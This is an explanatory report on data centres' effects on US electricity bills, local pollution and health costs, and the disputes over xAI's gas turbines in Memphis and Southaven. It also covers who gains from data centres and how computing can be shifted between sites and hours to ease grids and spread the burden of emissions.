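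How much data centres raise a household's bill depends on its utility. Where a utility owns its power plants and regulators set its prices from its costs, a new data centre nearby does not make an old plant more expensive. Customers there are more exposed to the cost of new plants and power lines. In states such as Maryland and New Jersey, utilities buy most of their power on the market, so high auction prices pass through to bills more directly. Dominion's customers in Virginia have some protection because the company owns many of its plants.

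Local price data also suggest increases, but they are easy to over-interpret. Bloomberg News reported in 2025 that wholesale prices in some areas near data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years. That is an extreme case, and the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had made electricity unusually cheap. Data centres also tend to be near cities, where power lines are often congested anyway, which can raise local wholesale prices. A utility normally charges all its households the same rate, so people beside a new data centre do not pay more than customers elsewhere in its service area.

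Nationally, average household electricity prices rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, who blame several regional pressures as well as demand. In Maine, for example, repairs after the 2024 winter storms alone cost a typical Central Maine Power household about $20 a month. From 2019 to 2025, though, prices fell after inflation in 23 states, including Iowa and Nebraska, which both have large data centres.

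Data centres might also raise bills everywhere by increasing demand for natural gas. Watten and colleagues leave this effect out of their estimate and expect it to have been small, since generating power for data centres used only about 2% of American gas in 2024. They acknowledge that conditions have changed since the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. American gas exporters have been running at full capacity, so extra demand at home now affects the domestic price more.

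### The auction planned for December 2026

At the start of December 2026, PJM's next capacity auction, for 2029/30, was still due to open on 9 December. The price cap applies to this auction, according to Power Magazine. The request to remove data centres from the forecast before the auction, which Howland reported in November, has so far failed.

PJM's board refused to delay the auction. Consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale markets, to postpone it, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They want data centres to buy capacity in a separate auction. They also warned FERC that it might not be able to order refunds after the auction.

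PJM replied that such a large change should not be decided through an emergency request made less than two weeks before the auction. It also said that removing data centres from the forecast could leave the region with too little capacity. The capacity objection is fair if the data centres open without anyone having bought capacity for them, because everyone on the grid would then face a higher risk of blackouts. A separate auction for that capacity would avoid this added risk, but PJM could not design one in a few days.

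The advocates have a strong argument about timing. The auction would take place two and a half years before the supply year begins, and Howland reported that utilities had just cut their forecasts sharply. A later auction might therefore avoid buying capacity for data centres that never open.

The market monitor, Joseph Bowring, supports a separate auction and would prefer data centres to contract for their own power plants. Those that could not would buy capacity under 15-year contracts. In March 2026, large technology companies pledged at the White House to protect other customers from higher prices. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A company that pays its own bill in full can still raise the auction price for everyone else.

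### How regulators divide the cost

For costs outside the auction, regulators decide what each group of customers pays. They first set the total that a utility may collect. As Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain, a state commission multiplies the depreciated value of the utility's plants and lines by an approved rate of return, then adds operating costs. A utility with $5 billion of assets and a 7% return, for example, may collect $350 million plus its operating costs. Utilities therefore earn more when they build more, which gives them a reason to welcome data centres and build generously for them.

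The commission then divides the total among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. It usually assigns some costs by how much electricity each class uses and others by how much it draws at peak times.

The method used to divide grid costs can greatly change how much each group of customers pays. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 1 GW, while a group of households averages 1 GW but reaches 2 GW on the hottest evening. They share a line that costs $90 million a year. If they split the cost by how much electricity they use, each side pays $45 million. If they split it by peak demand, the data centre pays $30 million and the households pay $60 million.

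Peak demand is often the fairer basis for dividing the cost, because it determines how large the line has to be. But if the utility built the line only because the data centre arrived, households pay at least $45 million for something they did not need. Households save money, however, if a data centre helps pay for an old line that already had room for it.

Watten and colleagues find no general sign that households subsidise larger customers. Within a state, when businesses and industry used 10% more electricity, households paid about 1% less for the same use. This is only a correlation, and low prices may also attract industry. Households served by a particular utility could still be worse off, even if the national pattern holds.

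The cost of long-distance lines is harder to assign because the lines serve several states. PJM spreads part of the cost of its largest lines across the whole region, so households in one state can help pay for lines that serve data centres in another. In 2026, FERC ordered PJM to justify its rules for large customers. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for these regional transmission upgrades.

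### What large-load tariffs require

A large-load tariff is a special rate and contract for very big customers. It is mainly meant to protect other customers if a data centre uses less power than it asked for or closes early.

Suppose a utility builds equipment for a 500 MW campus and charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. At full demand, the campus would pay $60 million a year. If it draws only 200 MW, it would pay $24 million, and other customers may have to cover much of the $36 million shortfall. Under a tariff that charges the campus for at least 85% of its contracted 500 MW, it would pay at least $51 million.

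The minimum charge only helps while the customer is there to pay it, so these tariffs also require long contracts, often with a fee for leaving early. Many also require collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, in case the developer goes bankrupt. Collateral matters most with small developers that set up a separate company for each project.

In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved one of the best-known examples, a tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves much of the Columbus area. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand for up to 12 years and show that they can afford to. Virginia has approved a similar rate for Dominion's largest customers, starting in January 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for power lines based on at least 85% of their contracted demand, and for generation based on at least 60%. Kansas, Michigan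 and Delaware have also pursued minimum bills or long contracts.

The early evidence is encouraging but limited. After the Ohio tariff took effect, requests from data centres fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, according to AEP Ohio. Developers with serious projects had little reason to drop out over a minimum payment, so most of the 17 GW reduction probably came from speculative requests. The utility can now plan for a more realistic level of demand and is less likely to build lines that nobody uses. Nobody has yet shown that the tariff has lowered household bills in Ohio, and the Virginia rate has not started.

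These tariffs also leave some costs uncovered. A transmission line can last 40 years or more, far longer than a 12- or 14-year contract. If the data centre leaves when its contract ends, the utility has to find another customer or recover the remaining cost from its other customers. A minimum payment can be too low if the tariff is based on average costs and the new equipment is unusually expensive.

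A state tariff cannot stop data centres from raising PJM's capacity price. Ohio can make a data centre pay for its own substation, but households in Ohio, New Jersey and Maryland still buy capacity in an auction that includes the data centre's demand. Lowering the price would take a change in PJM's rules or enough new power plants to end the shortage.

### Why the same rise weighs more on poor households

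Data centres would add around $110 a year to the bill of a PJM household with average use (10,500 kWh a year) through capacity charges alone, based on the monitor's estimate of $10.48 per megawatt-hour. This assumes that the utility passes on the whole cost in proportion to electricity use. Households may pay somewhat more because they use a lot of power at peak times, or less if their utility has long-term contracts or its own plants.

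An increase of $110 is 0.44% of a $25,000 household income. A household with an income of $150,000 might have a larger home and use 14,000 kWh, so it would pay about $147 more, or 0.1% of its income. The increase takes more than four times as large a share of the poorer household's income.

Poorer households also have fewer ways to cut their electricity use. Many rent homes with thin insulation or old electric heaters, and tenants usually cannot replace the heating or install solar panels. If they turn off the air conditioning in a heatwave to save money, they put their health at risk. Those who fall behind on their bills may have to pay late fees or have their power cut off.

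How much each household pays also depends on how the utility collects the money. If it recovers $110 per household through a fixed monthly charge, a pensioner in a small flat pays the same as a family in a large house. If it charges by the kilowatt-hour, the pensioner pays less, but a poor family with electric heating may pay more. An income-based discount targets help better, although other customers usually fund it.

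Low-income customers are also at a disadvantage when regulators set rates. Utilities know far more about their own costs than the commissions and consumer advocates who check them, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite evidence that this gap hurts poorer households most. California and New York are trying to correct for it by making fairness between income groups part of utility regulation.

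## Which communities bear the pollution, and which share the gains?

A utility's customers share its higher costs, but pollution spreads beyond its service area. People beside a data centre may hear its fans and breathe exhaust from its diesel generators. Most of the pollution from its electricity comes from power plants elsewhere and can reach people hundreds of kilometres from the site. Fairness also depends on whether either group had a say in the decision. Most published research covers only who lives nearby.

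### Who lives near data centres?

*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025), a study for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative research network, covers 550 American data centres in the records of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 4 million people live within a mile of one. Compared with the national median, these residents are more often people of colour and live with more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot, but they are not usually poorer.

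Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can pass deep into the lungs. Nitrogen dioxide comes from burning fuel, irritates the airways and helps form smog.

In the sample, neighbourhoods with larger shares of people of colour had more of all three pollutants. The pattern was weaker when Hampton and Nost compared each neighbourhood with its own state instead of the whole country, but in that comparison poorer neighbourhoods had more nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot. Some press accounts overstate the result. Mahoney writes in *After a white town rejected a data center* that the communities closest to data centres are "overwhelmingly" non-white, but the study uses that word only for the most polluted neighbourhoods in its sample.

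The advocacy group Front and Centered mapped 81 data centres in Washington State, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. More than half are in the census tracts with the highest shares of people of colour. Nearly half are in tracts that score 7 or more out of 10 on the state's map of environmental health risks, which combines pollution with poverty and other disadvantages. The second result is weaker than it sounds because the map sorts tracts into ten groups of equal size, so about 40% of all tracts score 7 or more.

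Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also looked at the census tracts around the 5,105 campuses in their study, discussed earlier. A tract typically has about 4,000 residents.

| Average for tracts | Sites opened 2010–2023 | Sites opened 2024–2025 | Sites planned for 2026–2030 | No data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white residents | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Median income | $95,200 | $112,900 | $91,600 | $85,700 |
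| Residents in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Rural residents | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |
| People per square kilometre | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | About 2,080 |

According to the paper's summary, data centres are not systematically in places with more non-white residents. That is true of the planned sites, but the sites that had opened by 2023 are in tracts noticeably less white than the rest of the country, which matches Hampton and Nost's findings. Planned sites probably differ because developers have moved from the edges of diverse cities to the countryside, where they can find enough land and power for a large campus.

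### Why the answer depends on the comparison

Suppose 45% of the people within a mile of a data centre in Maryland are people of colour. That is above the national figure of about 42% but below Maryland's, which is more than half. The national comparison helps show who lives near the industry as a whole. Comparing the site's neighbours with those of other plots in the region that have similar land and power lines would better test whether developers favour certain communities.

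The choice of area also affects who is counted as living near a data centre. A one-mile circle can take in thousands of flats in a city but only a dozen houses in farmland. Rural census tracts can be very large, so a tract's average may include people who live 20 km from the site but leave out those across the road if the road is the tract boundary. Averages per tract also give a small server building the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

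The studies also use different samples. Hampton and Nost cover 550 sites with environmental permits, just under 10% of American data centres. Because they have permits, these sites may be larger or more urban than average. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues include projects that may never be built.

None of the three studies can show that data centres caused the pollution nearby. The EPA's figures cover pollution from all sources, and data centres near cities are often close to motorways, airports and warehouses. A site that draws all its power from the grid burns fuel only when it tests its generators or needs to use them. The studies also don't record whether the residents or the data centre arrived first, or what a developer knew about the neighbours when it chose the land.

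### How researchers estimate deaths from distant power plants

Nobody can trace a particular death to a data centre, so researchers calculate the harm in steps. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, does this for about 2,800 American sites that were running in 2025. Muller estimates each site's annual electricity use, assuming a load factor of 55%, and multiplies it by the average emissions of all the power plants in its grid region. A model of the atmosphere then estimates how far the emissions travel, how gases such as sulphur dioxide turn into fine particles, and how much the particle level rises in each county. The last step gives the deaths:

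additional deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × increase in PM2.5))

The value of β comes from studies that followed large groups of Americans for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. The study Muller mainly relies on implies a β of about 0.006.

Take a county of 1 million people in which 1% die in a normal year. If power plants that supply data centres raise its particle level by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, the formula gives about three more deaths a year. Muller values each death at about $10 million, a figure economists derive from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce their risk of dying. The county's loss would be about $30 million a year. In a county of 10,000 people, the same increase would cause about one extra death every 33 years.

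Large cities therefore bear much of the total harm, even where the air gets only slightly worse. Muller estimates that Houston, Dallas and San Antonio each lose more than $10 million a year. Chicago, Detroit, Pittsburgh and Cleveland also have high losses, and the estimated damage is significant even in Boston.

### What the health estimates find

In an early and widely quoted estimate, *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) projected that the health costs of American data centres could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. The projection started from state-level electricity figures for 2023, which soon went out of date.

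Muller puts the total damage from all data centres in 2025 at $24.6 billion. This includes cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damage. Climate damage, which falls on the whole world over many decades, accounts for $20 billion of the total. Local and regional air pollution accounts for the other $4.6 billion, equivalent to roughly 460 deaths a year at $10 million a death. If AI uses about 15% of the electricity, its share of the air pollution cost is around $700 million.

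Damage per unit of electricity varies widely between states. The last column applies each state's rate to the 7 TWh a year used by the 1 GW campus from earlier sections.

| State | Data centres' electricity use | Air pollution damage | Damage per MWh | Damage from a 7 TWh campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 9.5 TWh | $391m | $41 | $289m |
| Ohio | 13.5 TWh | $419m | $31 | $217m |
| Virginia | 46.4 TWh | $869m | $19 | $131m |
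| Texas | 36.2 TWh | $468m | $13 | $90m |
| Oregon | 18.2 TWh | $150m | $8 | $58m |

Moving the campus from Iowa to Oregon would cut the estimated damage by 80%. Much of the difference comes from coal, which releases far more sulphur dioxide than gas does.

Muller estimates the total at $10 billion to $33 billion. The low end comes from using a lower cost per tonne of carbon dioxide, which doesn't change the health cost. The health cost depends heavily on β. When Muller takes β from another long-running study, the total rises by $6.1 billion. All of that increase must come from air pollution, so the health cost more than doubles, to about $10.7 billion.

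Damage estimates also depend on which power plants are counted. Muller uses the grid's average emissions, while Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use emissions from the plants that respond to extra demand. Their estimates range from $4 to $17 per megawatt-hour across 13 regions, all below Muller's national average of $18. Marginal carbon emissions are often higher than the average, but marginal health damage can be lower, because the plant that responds often burns gas while the average includes coal.

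Muller counts only deaths from fine particles, not asthma attacks or other illness. The method also excludes generators on the data centres' own land. Han and colleagues estimated that Northern Virginia's backup diesel generators alone impose health costs of $220 million to $300 million a year. They assumed that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, so the estimate would halve if the true figure were 5%. The blogger Masley disputes the estimate in *A crash course on US air pollution*, partly because it seems implausibly large compared with the local tax revenue from data centres.

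Neither Muller nor Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues break down the harm by race or income, so we can say roughly which cities bear most of it, but not whether poor or non-white residents bear more than their share. EESI's *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks* describes a bill in Congress that would require the Energy Department to study the effects on those communities.

### Memphis and Southaven

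The people exposed to the pollution are easier to identify where a data centre burns its own fuel near homes. The best-known dispute concerns xAI, which opened its first Colossus data centre in 2024 in a former appliance factory in South Memphis, Tennessee. The site's grid connection could supply only 8 MW, so the company brought in gas turbines. The county health department said it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. By April 2025, aerial images showed 35 turbines at the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city.

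xAI replied that its temporary turbines complied with the law. In July 2025, the county gave it a permit for 15 of them.

In June 2025, contractors working for the city of Memphis sampled the air at three places and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they tested for, which did not include ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels close to xAI's site were 79% higher than before the company arrived. Neither result is enough to estimate the effect on health, because a few days of sampling can miss the worst conditions and peak levels are a poor guide to what residents breathe over a year.

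The legal fight has since moved to the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which power the company's second campus, Colossus 2. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need air permits. It classed them as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

In January 2026, the EPA revised its standards for new gas turbines and said that large ones need permits even for temporary use. The revision did not stop xAI's power plant. A month later, Simon (2026) reported in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* that new images showed the company still breaking the EPA's rules.

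The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary in April. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the NAACP's complaint lists at least 27 turbines without permits, totalling 495 MW, which the group says could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the turbines ran constantly, that would be about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour. A large new gas plant with catalytic controls can emit less than a tenth as much for the same amount of electricity.

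Emails from regulators showed that the number of turbines had grown further, to 59 by July, about twice what the company had admitted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) says the plant can now emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice is one of the NAACP's legal representatives, and its figures are for potential, not measured, emissions.

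Stanciuc also reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. This figure excludes people on the Mississippi side, including those in Southaven, so it is not the share for everyone within that distance.

The federal government has tried to end the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI. On 19 October, the district court ruled that the Justice Department could join the case but had no right to dismiss it on its own. Days later, Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department does have that right.

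On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. The company had argued that it relied on the state's exemption. Stan reports that the judge accepted that the state had told xAI its position, but ruled that the court did not have to follow it and that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties, which can reach $124,426 a day for each violation.

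State regulators have been more favourable to the company. Ireland's (2026) *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* reports that the state's permit board upheld its approval of 41 permanent turbines in November, after a two-day hearing. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* notes that the regulator was ruling on its own decision. The permit does not settle the NAACP's case, which concerns the temporary turbines.

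Residents have also proposed a class action against the company, now part of SpaceX, over noise and lost home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that Mississippi accuses the company of starting construction without water permits, and that the company has told investors the penalties could reach $6.1 million. Thomas estimates that AI data centres bring in $10 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 400 MW site would bring in $6.1 million in less than a day. Elon Musk announced two more data centres for the company in late October, according to Harress's *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026).

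### Who had a say?

Many people in Memphis, including city council members, learned of the first Colossus project on the day xAI announced it or the day before. People in Memphis also live close enough to breathe emissions from the plant across the state line in Southaven, but a Mississippi board issues its permits, and Memphis residents cannot vote for the officials who oversee it.

In Colleton County, South Carolina, developers want to build nine data centres on timberland and wetlands near a wildlife refuge. They had already failed to build a similar campus in a mostly white county in Georgia, Mahoney reports. When residents of the largely Black community near the South Carolina site met in a church in December 2025, many had heard of the plan only a week earlier. A pastor whose church is within sight of the land did not know about it until an activist phoned him. The project needs a special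 exception because the county has zoned the area for rural development.

The sequence of sites looks bad, but it does not prove that the developers chose the second site because of its residents' race. They would also have needed cheap land and a large power supply, and Colleton County may have offered both. Whatever their motive, the lack of notice is a problem because residents who rely on private wells had little time to find out how much water the campus would take.

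Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a technology company is buying, and a rival that learns of the project might claim the grid capacity first. Companies therefore often buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. The reasons for secrecy become much weaker once the company controls the land, which is usually before it needs zoning approval.

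Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow as sites move to rural areas, because small counties have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a large company. Fragmented permitting also worsens the imbalance. In Washington State, separate authorities deal with zoning, water, energy and air quality, and the state keeps no official list of data centres, so Front and Centered had to compile its own. Residents can sue after a plant opens, as in Southaven, but by then they have already breathed its emissions. In November 2026, voters in several places rejected data centre projects, but people downwind in another county or state cannot vote on them.

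### Who gains?

Local tax revenue is often the largest benefit. Masley reports that data centres in Northern Virginia's two main host counties bring in about $1.2 billion a year. That is roughly $1,300 per resident, and it helps pay for schools and lower tax rates on homes. The $869 million of air pollution damage from Virginia's data centres spreads over many counties and several states, most of which receive none of this tax. Few other places do as well as Northern Virginia, because many states and counties give up part of the revenue to attract a project.

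The evidence on jobs is positive but uneven. Ma summarises recent studies in which private-sector employment rose by 3.5% to 5% over five to six years in counties that gained their first large data centre. In a county with 100,000 private-sector jobs, that is 3,500 to 5,000 more. A data centre usually has only dozens to a few hundred permanent staff, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from construction, suppliers and local spending, or from growth that was already under way when the developer chose the county.

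These studies find weak or negligible gains in rural counties. A city already has electricians, equipment suppliers and hotels, so more of the money stays there. In a small county, contractors often bring their crews from elsewhere, and the crews leave when construction ends. This matters more as the industry moves into rural areas. In the tracts around planned sites, 41% of residents are rural, compared with 8% around sites that opened from 2010 to 2023. A rural county may still gain a lot of tax revenue, and a few hundred jobs are a lot for a small place, but it is unlikely to see the employment growth of a suburb.

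According to the studies Ma cites, house prices tend to rise in host counties, which benefits owners and makes life harder for tenants. Noise from a nearby plant can lower the value of individual homes, as the Southaven residents allege. People who get neither the jobs nor the tax revenue also pay higher electricity bills.

Muller compares the damage with the industry's economic output in each state. Virginia's data centres cause about 17% of the national damage, but the state has less than 3% of the data processing and hosting industry's output. California has 37% of the output and causes 2% of the damage. The mismatch probably reflects where companies have their offices and well-paid staff. The comparison omits customers' gains from the computing, which could far exceed the damage, but those customers may live anywhere.

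Americans see the same trade-off. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), a survey of 8,512 adults, 25% said data centres were mostly good for local jobs and 15% said mostly bad. Only 6% said they were mostly good for the quality of life of people nearby, while 30% said mostly bad. People who had heard a lot about data centres were more negative on every question. The survey was national, so it does not show what people who live beside a data centre think.

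### Hosting computing for users in other countries

The same separation can occur between countries. Johor, in Malaysia, hosts computing that Singapore has little room or power for. Malaysia generates most of its electricity from coal and gas, and one of its large coal plants, Tanjung Bin, is in Johor. When someone in Singapore uses a model that runs in Johor, the greenhouse gas emissions count towards Malaysia's national total, and people near Malaysian power plants breathe much of the pollution.

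Malaysia also gains construction work, land sales, electricity revenue and some skilled jobs. But imported chips make up much of a data centre's cost, and the profits go mostly to foreign owners. If the American pattern holds, the sites will provide few permanent jobs for the electricity they use, and their value to Malaysia will depend heavily on how much tax the government collects.

Rich countries also host computing for users elsewhere. The United States has most of the world's identified AI capacity and serves users everywhere, so people in Ohio and Memphis breathe pollution from computing for customers abroad. Unlike in poorer host countries, domestic companies own much of the industry, and their profits, salaries and taxes stay largely in the United States, though not necessarily in Ohio or Memphis.

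Zhou and Zou (2026), in *Who pays for AI?*, find that recent policies in several countries share the principle that whoever causes a new grid cost should pay it. A host government can use its electricity tariff to charge a foreign company for the substation it needs. Charging for illness and deaths from power plant pollution is harder, because the government needs an estimate of the harm and a tax or emissions limit that covers it.

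The usual way of estimating that harm can also make it look smaller in a poorer country. Muller gives every American life the same dollar value, regardless of income, but comparisons between countries often scale the value to average income. Malaysia's average income is about a seventh of the American level at market exchange rates, so 100 deaths from power plant pollution would count as $1 billion in the United States and about $140 million in Malaysia. A company that chose sites by health cost in dollars could then prefer the country where more people would die. Comparing deaths or years of life lost would avoid this.

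## Can computing be shifted to other places or hours?

The pollution from the electricity used for computing depends on where and when the work runs, and a data centre operator can change both. It can shift work to another site by redirecting users' requests or starting a training run there. It can shift work to another time by slowing, pausing or delaying jobs. A battery has a similar effect on the grid to delaying jobs, because it supplies the site during a shortage and recharges later, but the servers keep running.

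### Which work can move or wait?

| Work | Can it run elsewhere? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat, voice and search | Often, if another site has the model and free chips | Hardly at all |
| Batch jobs, such as summarising a million documents | Yes | Usually for hours |
| Fine-tuning and smaller training runs | Yes, after saving their progress | Yes |
| The largest training runs | Rarely, because few other sites are big enough | Yes, but a pause idles thousands of chips |

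Nobody knows precisely how data centres' load divides between these types. Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, assume that 30% of it must run at once, 50% can move to another hour or site, and 20% can stop at short notice. They base this split on industry estimates, not metered load. They also cite hardware tests in which typical AI jobs could vary their power by 18% to 55% of the average. Other research they cite suggests that a very large data centre could give up about a quarter of its power for several hours, which is the safer figure for planning.

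Training can also move between regions, though the evidence covers only slow moves. Khanal and colleagues report that Meta used more than one region for about 30% of its training workloads over one 30-day period. Meta's software moves these workloads from day to day to balance the supply of chips, which is much easier than moving them out of a region within an hour of a grid emergency.

### Geographical load balancing

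A company with many sites has to decide which one handles each request. Engineers call this geographical load balancing, and the simplest rule is to use the nearest site. A company can instead treat it as an optimisation problem. If x<sub>ij</sub> is the work that site i does for users in area j, the software chooses every x<sub>ij</sub> to minimise:

total cost = sum over all sites of (electricity used × price)

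To minimise emissions, it replaces the price with the carbon intensity. The choice has to meet three conditions:

- Some site does all the work from each area.
- No site takes more work than its servers can handle.
- x<sub>ij</sub> is zero if the delay would be too long or the law keeps the data elsewhere.

The software solves the problem again every few minutes or every hour, as prices, demand and the weather change.

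### When the lowest total burdens one community most

Suppose two sites share 100 MWh of work, and either could do all of it. The power plants that supply site A emit 400 g/kWh, and those that supply site B emit 500 g/kWh. People near each group of plants breathe the pollution.

| Rule | Work at A | Work at B | Emissions from A's plants | Emissions from B's plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
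| Equal split | 50 MWh | 50 MWh | 20 t | 25 t | 45 t |
| Lowest total | 100 MWh | 0 | 40 t | 0 | 40 t |
| Smallest burden on the worst-off region | 55.6 MWh | 44.4 MWh | 22.2 t | 22.2 t | 44.4 t |

Minimising the total cuts emissions by 11% compared with an equal split, but doubles them for the people near A's plants. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, add a term to prevent this:

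minimise: total + μ × the burden on the worst-off region

The weight μ sets how much fairness matters. In the example, moving 1 MWh from A to B adds 0.1 tonnes to the total and takes 0.4 tonnes off A's burden, so the move is worthwhile if μ is above 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. Above that value, the software moves work to B until each region's burden is 22.2 tonnes.

Li and colleagues simulated ten 1 MW data centres in the United States, Europe and Asia over 18 days, using recorded power use from the language model BLOOM. Their method minimises energy cost plus one term for the highest carbon emissions in any region and another for the highest water use.

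| Rule | Average carbon per site | Highest site | Average energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest site | 111.8 t | 143.5 t | $47,000 |
| Lowest energy cost | 118.2 t | 205.1 t | $29,200 |
| Lowest carbon | 90.5 t | 166.8 t | $47,700 |
| Fairness terms, future unknown | 105.7 t | 139.4 t | $37,600 |
| Fairness terms, perfect foresight | 102.6 t | 128.8 t | $36,100 |

Compared with sending requests to the nearest site, minimising carbon cut total emissions by 19% but raised emissions at the highest-emitting site by 16%. The fairness terms cut emissions at the highest-emitting site by 10% with perfect foresight, but by only 3% without it. A region's burden builds up over weeks, and the software has to route each request before it knows how much work and clean power will come later.

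Tonnes of carbon are also a poor measure of local harm, which depends on the fuel and on how many people live downwind. The method can give vulnerable places more weight, but the simulation weighted all ten equally. In a follow-up, *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI*, Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness between regions should be a priority in managing AI systems. Estimates of health damage per megawatt-hour would serve that aim better than carbon figures.

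### How average carbon intensity can mislead

Li and colleagues calculate emissions from the average carbon intensity of each grid. A company that shifts work based on these averages can increase emissions, because a grid's marginal emissions may be much higher than its average.

Suppose grid A gets two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants and one-third from coal plants that emit 900 g of CO2 per kWh, for an average of 300 g/kWh. Grid B gets 90% from gas plants that emit 420 g/kWh and 10% from wind, for an average of about 380 g/kWh. A company moves 100 MWh of work from B to A and uses these averages to report a saving of 8 tonnes. But A's nuclear plants are already at full output, so its coal plants supply the extra power. They emit 90 tonnes more while B's gas plants emit 42 tonnes less, so the move adds 48 tonnes in total.

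A company can make the same mistake by delaying work until an hour with a lower average emission rate. Using marginal emission rates instead would avoid this, at least for small shifts.

### How much new load could existing grids take?

Grids have a lot of unused capacity outside peak hours. The American system's average load is about 55% of its peak, according to EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026). A data centre that cut its demand during the worst hours could use some of this capacity without raising the peak.

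*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a widely quoted Duke University report, estimated how much new load would fit on 22 grids that serve 95% of the country's peak load. It added a constant new load to the grids' hourly demand from 2016 to 2024, and cut the new load whenever total demand would have passed the highest seasonal peak in those nine years.

For example, if a grid's record demand is 100 GW and its existing customers are using 97 GW, a new 5 GW load has to drop by 2 GW to keep the total within that record. When existing customers use the full 100 GW, the new load has to switch off completely.

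| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

On average, the new load would keep at least half its power in 88% of the hours with a cut.

Norris and colleagues call this a first estimate and say the country will still need new plants and lines. They left out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start. They also applied the summer peak to April, May, September and October, when owners often shut plants for maintenance, so the grid may not be able to serve that much load. On the other hand, they did not count the reserve plants that grids keep above their record peak.

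Johnson and colleagues tested the idea in their model of 16 American regions. They agree that the new load would give up little energy, less than 0.1% a year if 50 GW were added in the best places with no new power plants. No region would need cuts in more than 20 hours a year. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new load would have to cut more than 90% of its demand in at least one hour. At 100 GW, the average region would need cuts in 146 hours a year, and the longest period of cuts in any region would last 43 hours.

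Where the new load is located matters even more. Without new plants, the 13 GW of data centres planned for the South Atlantic region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Johnson and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit, partly because the results don't account for bottlenecks within each region. However, they also assume no region had spare capacity in 2024, so their estimate could be too low for regions that did.

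### What have field trials achieved?

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of flexible power use on 256 AI chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. During two local demand peaks in May 2025, software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours by slowing chips, pausing jobs or running jobs on fewer chips.

The researchers labelled each job by how much it could slow down. Some could not slow at all, and the most flexible could lose up to half their speed over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments, all 212 jobs stayed within their limits. The software did not slow live user requests, so the whole reduction in power use had to come from the other jobs.

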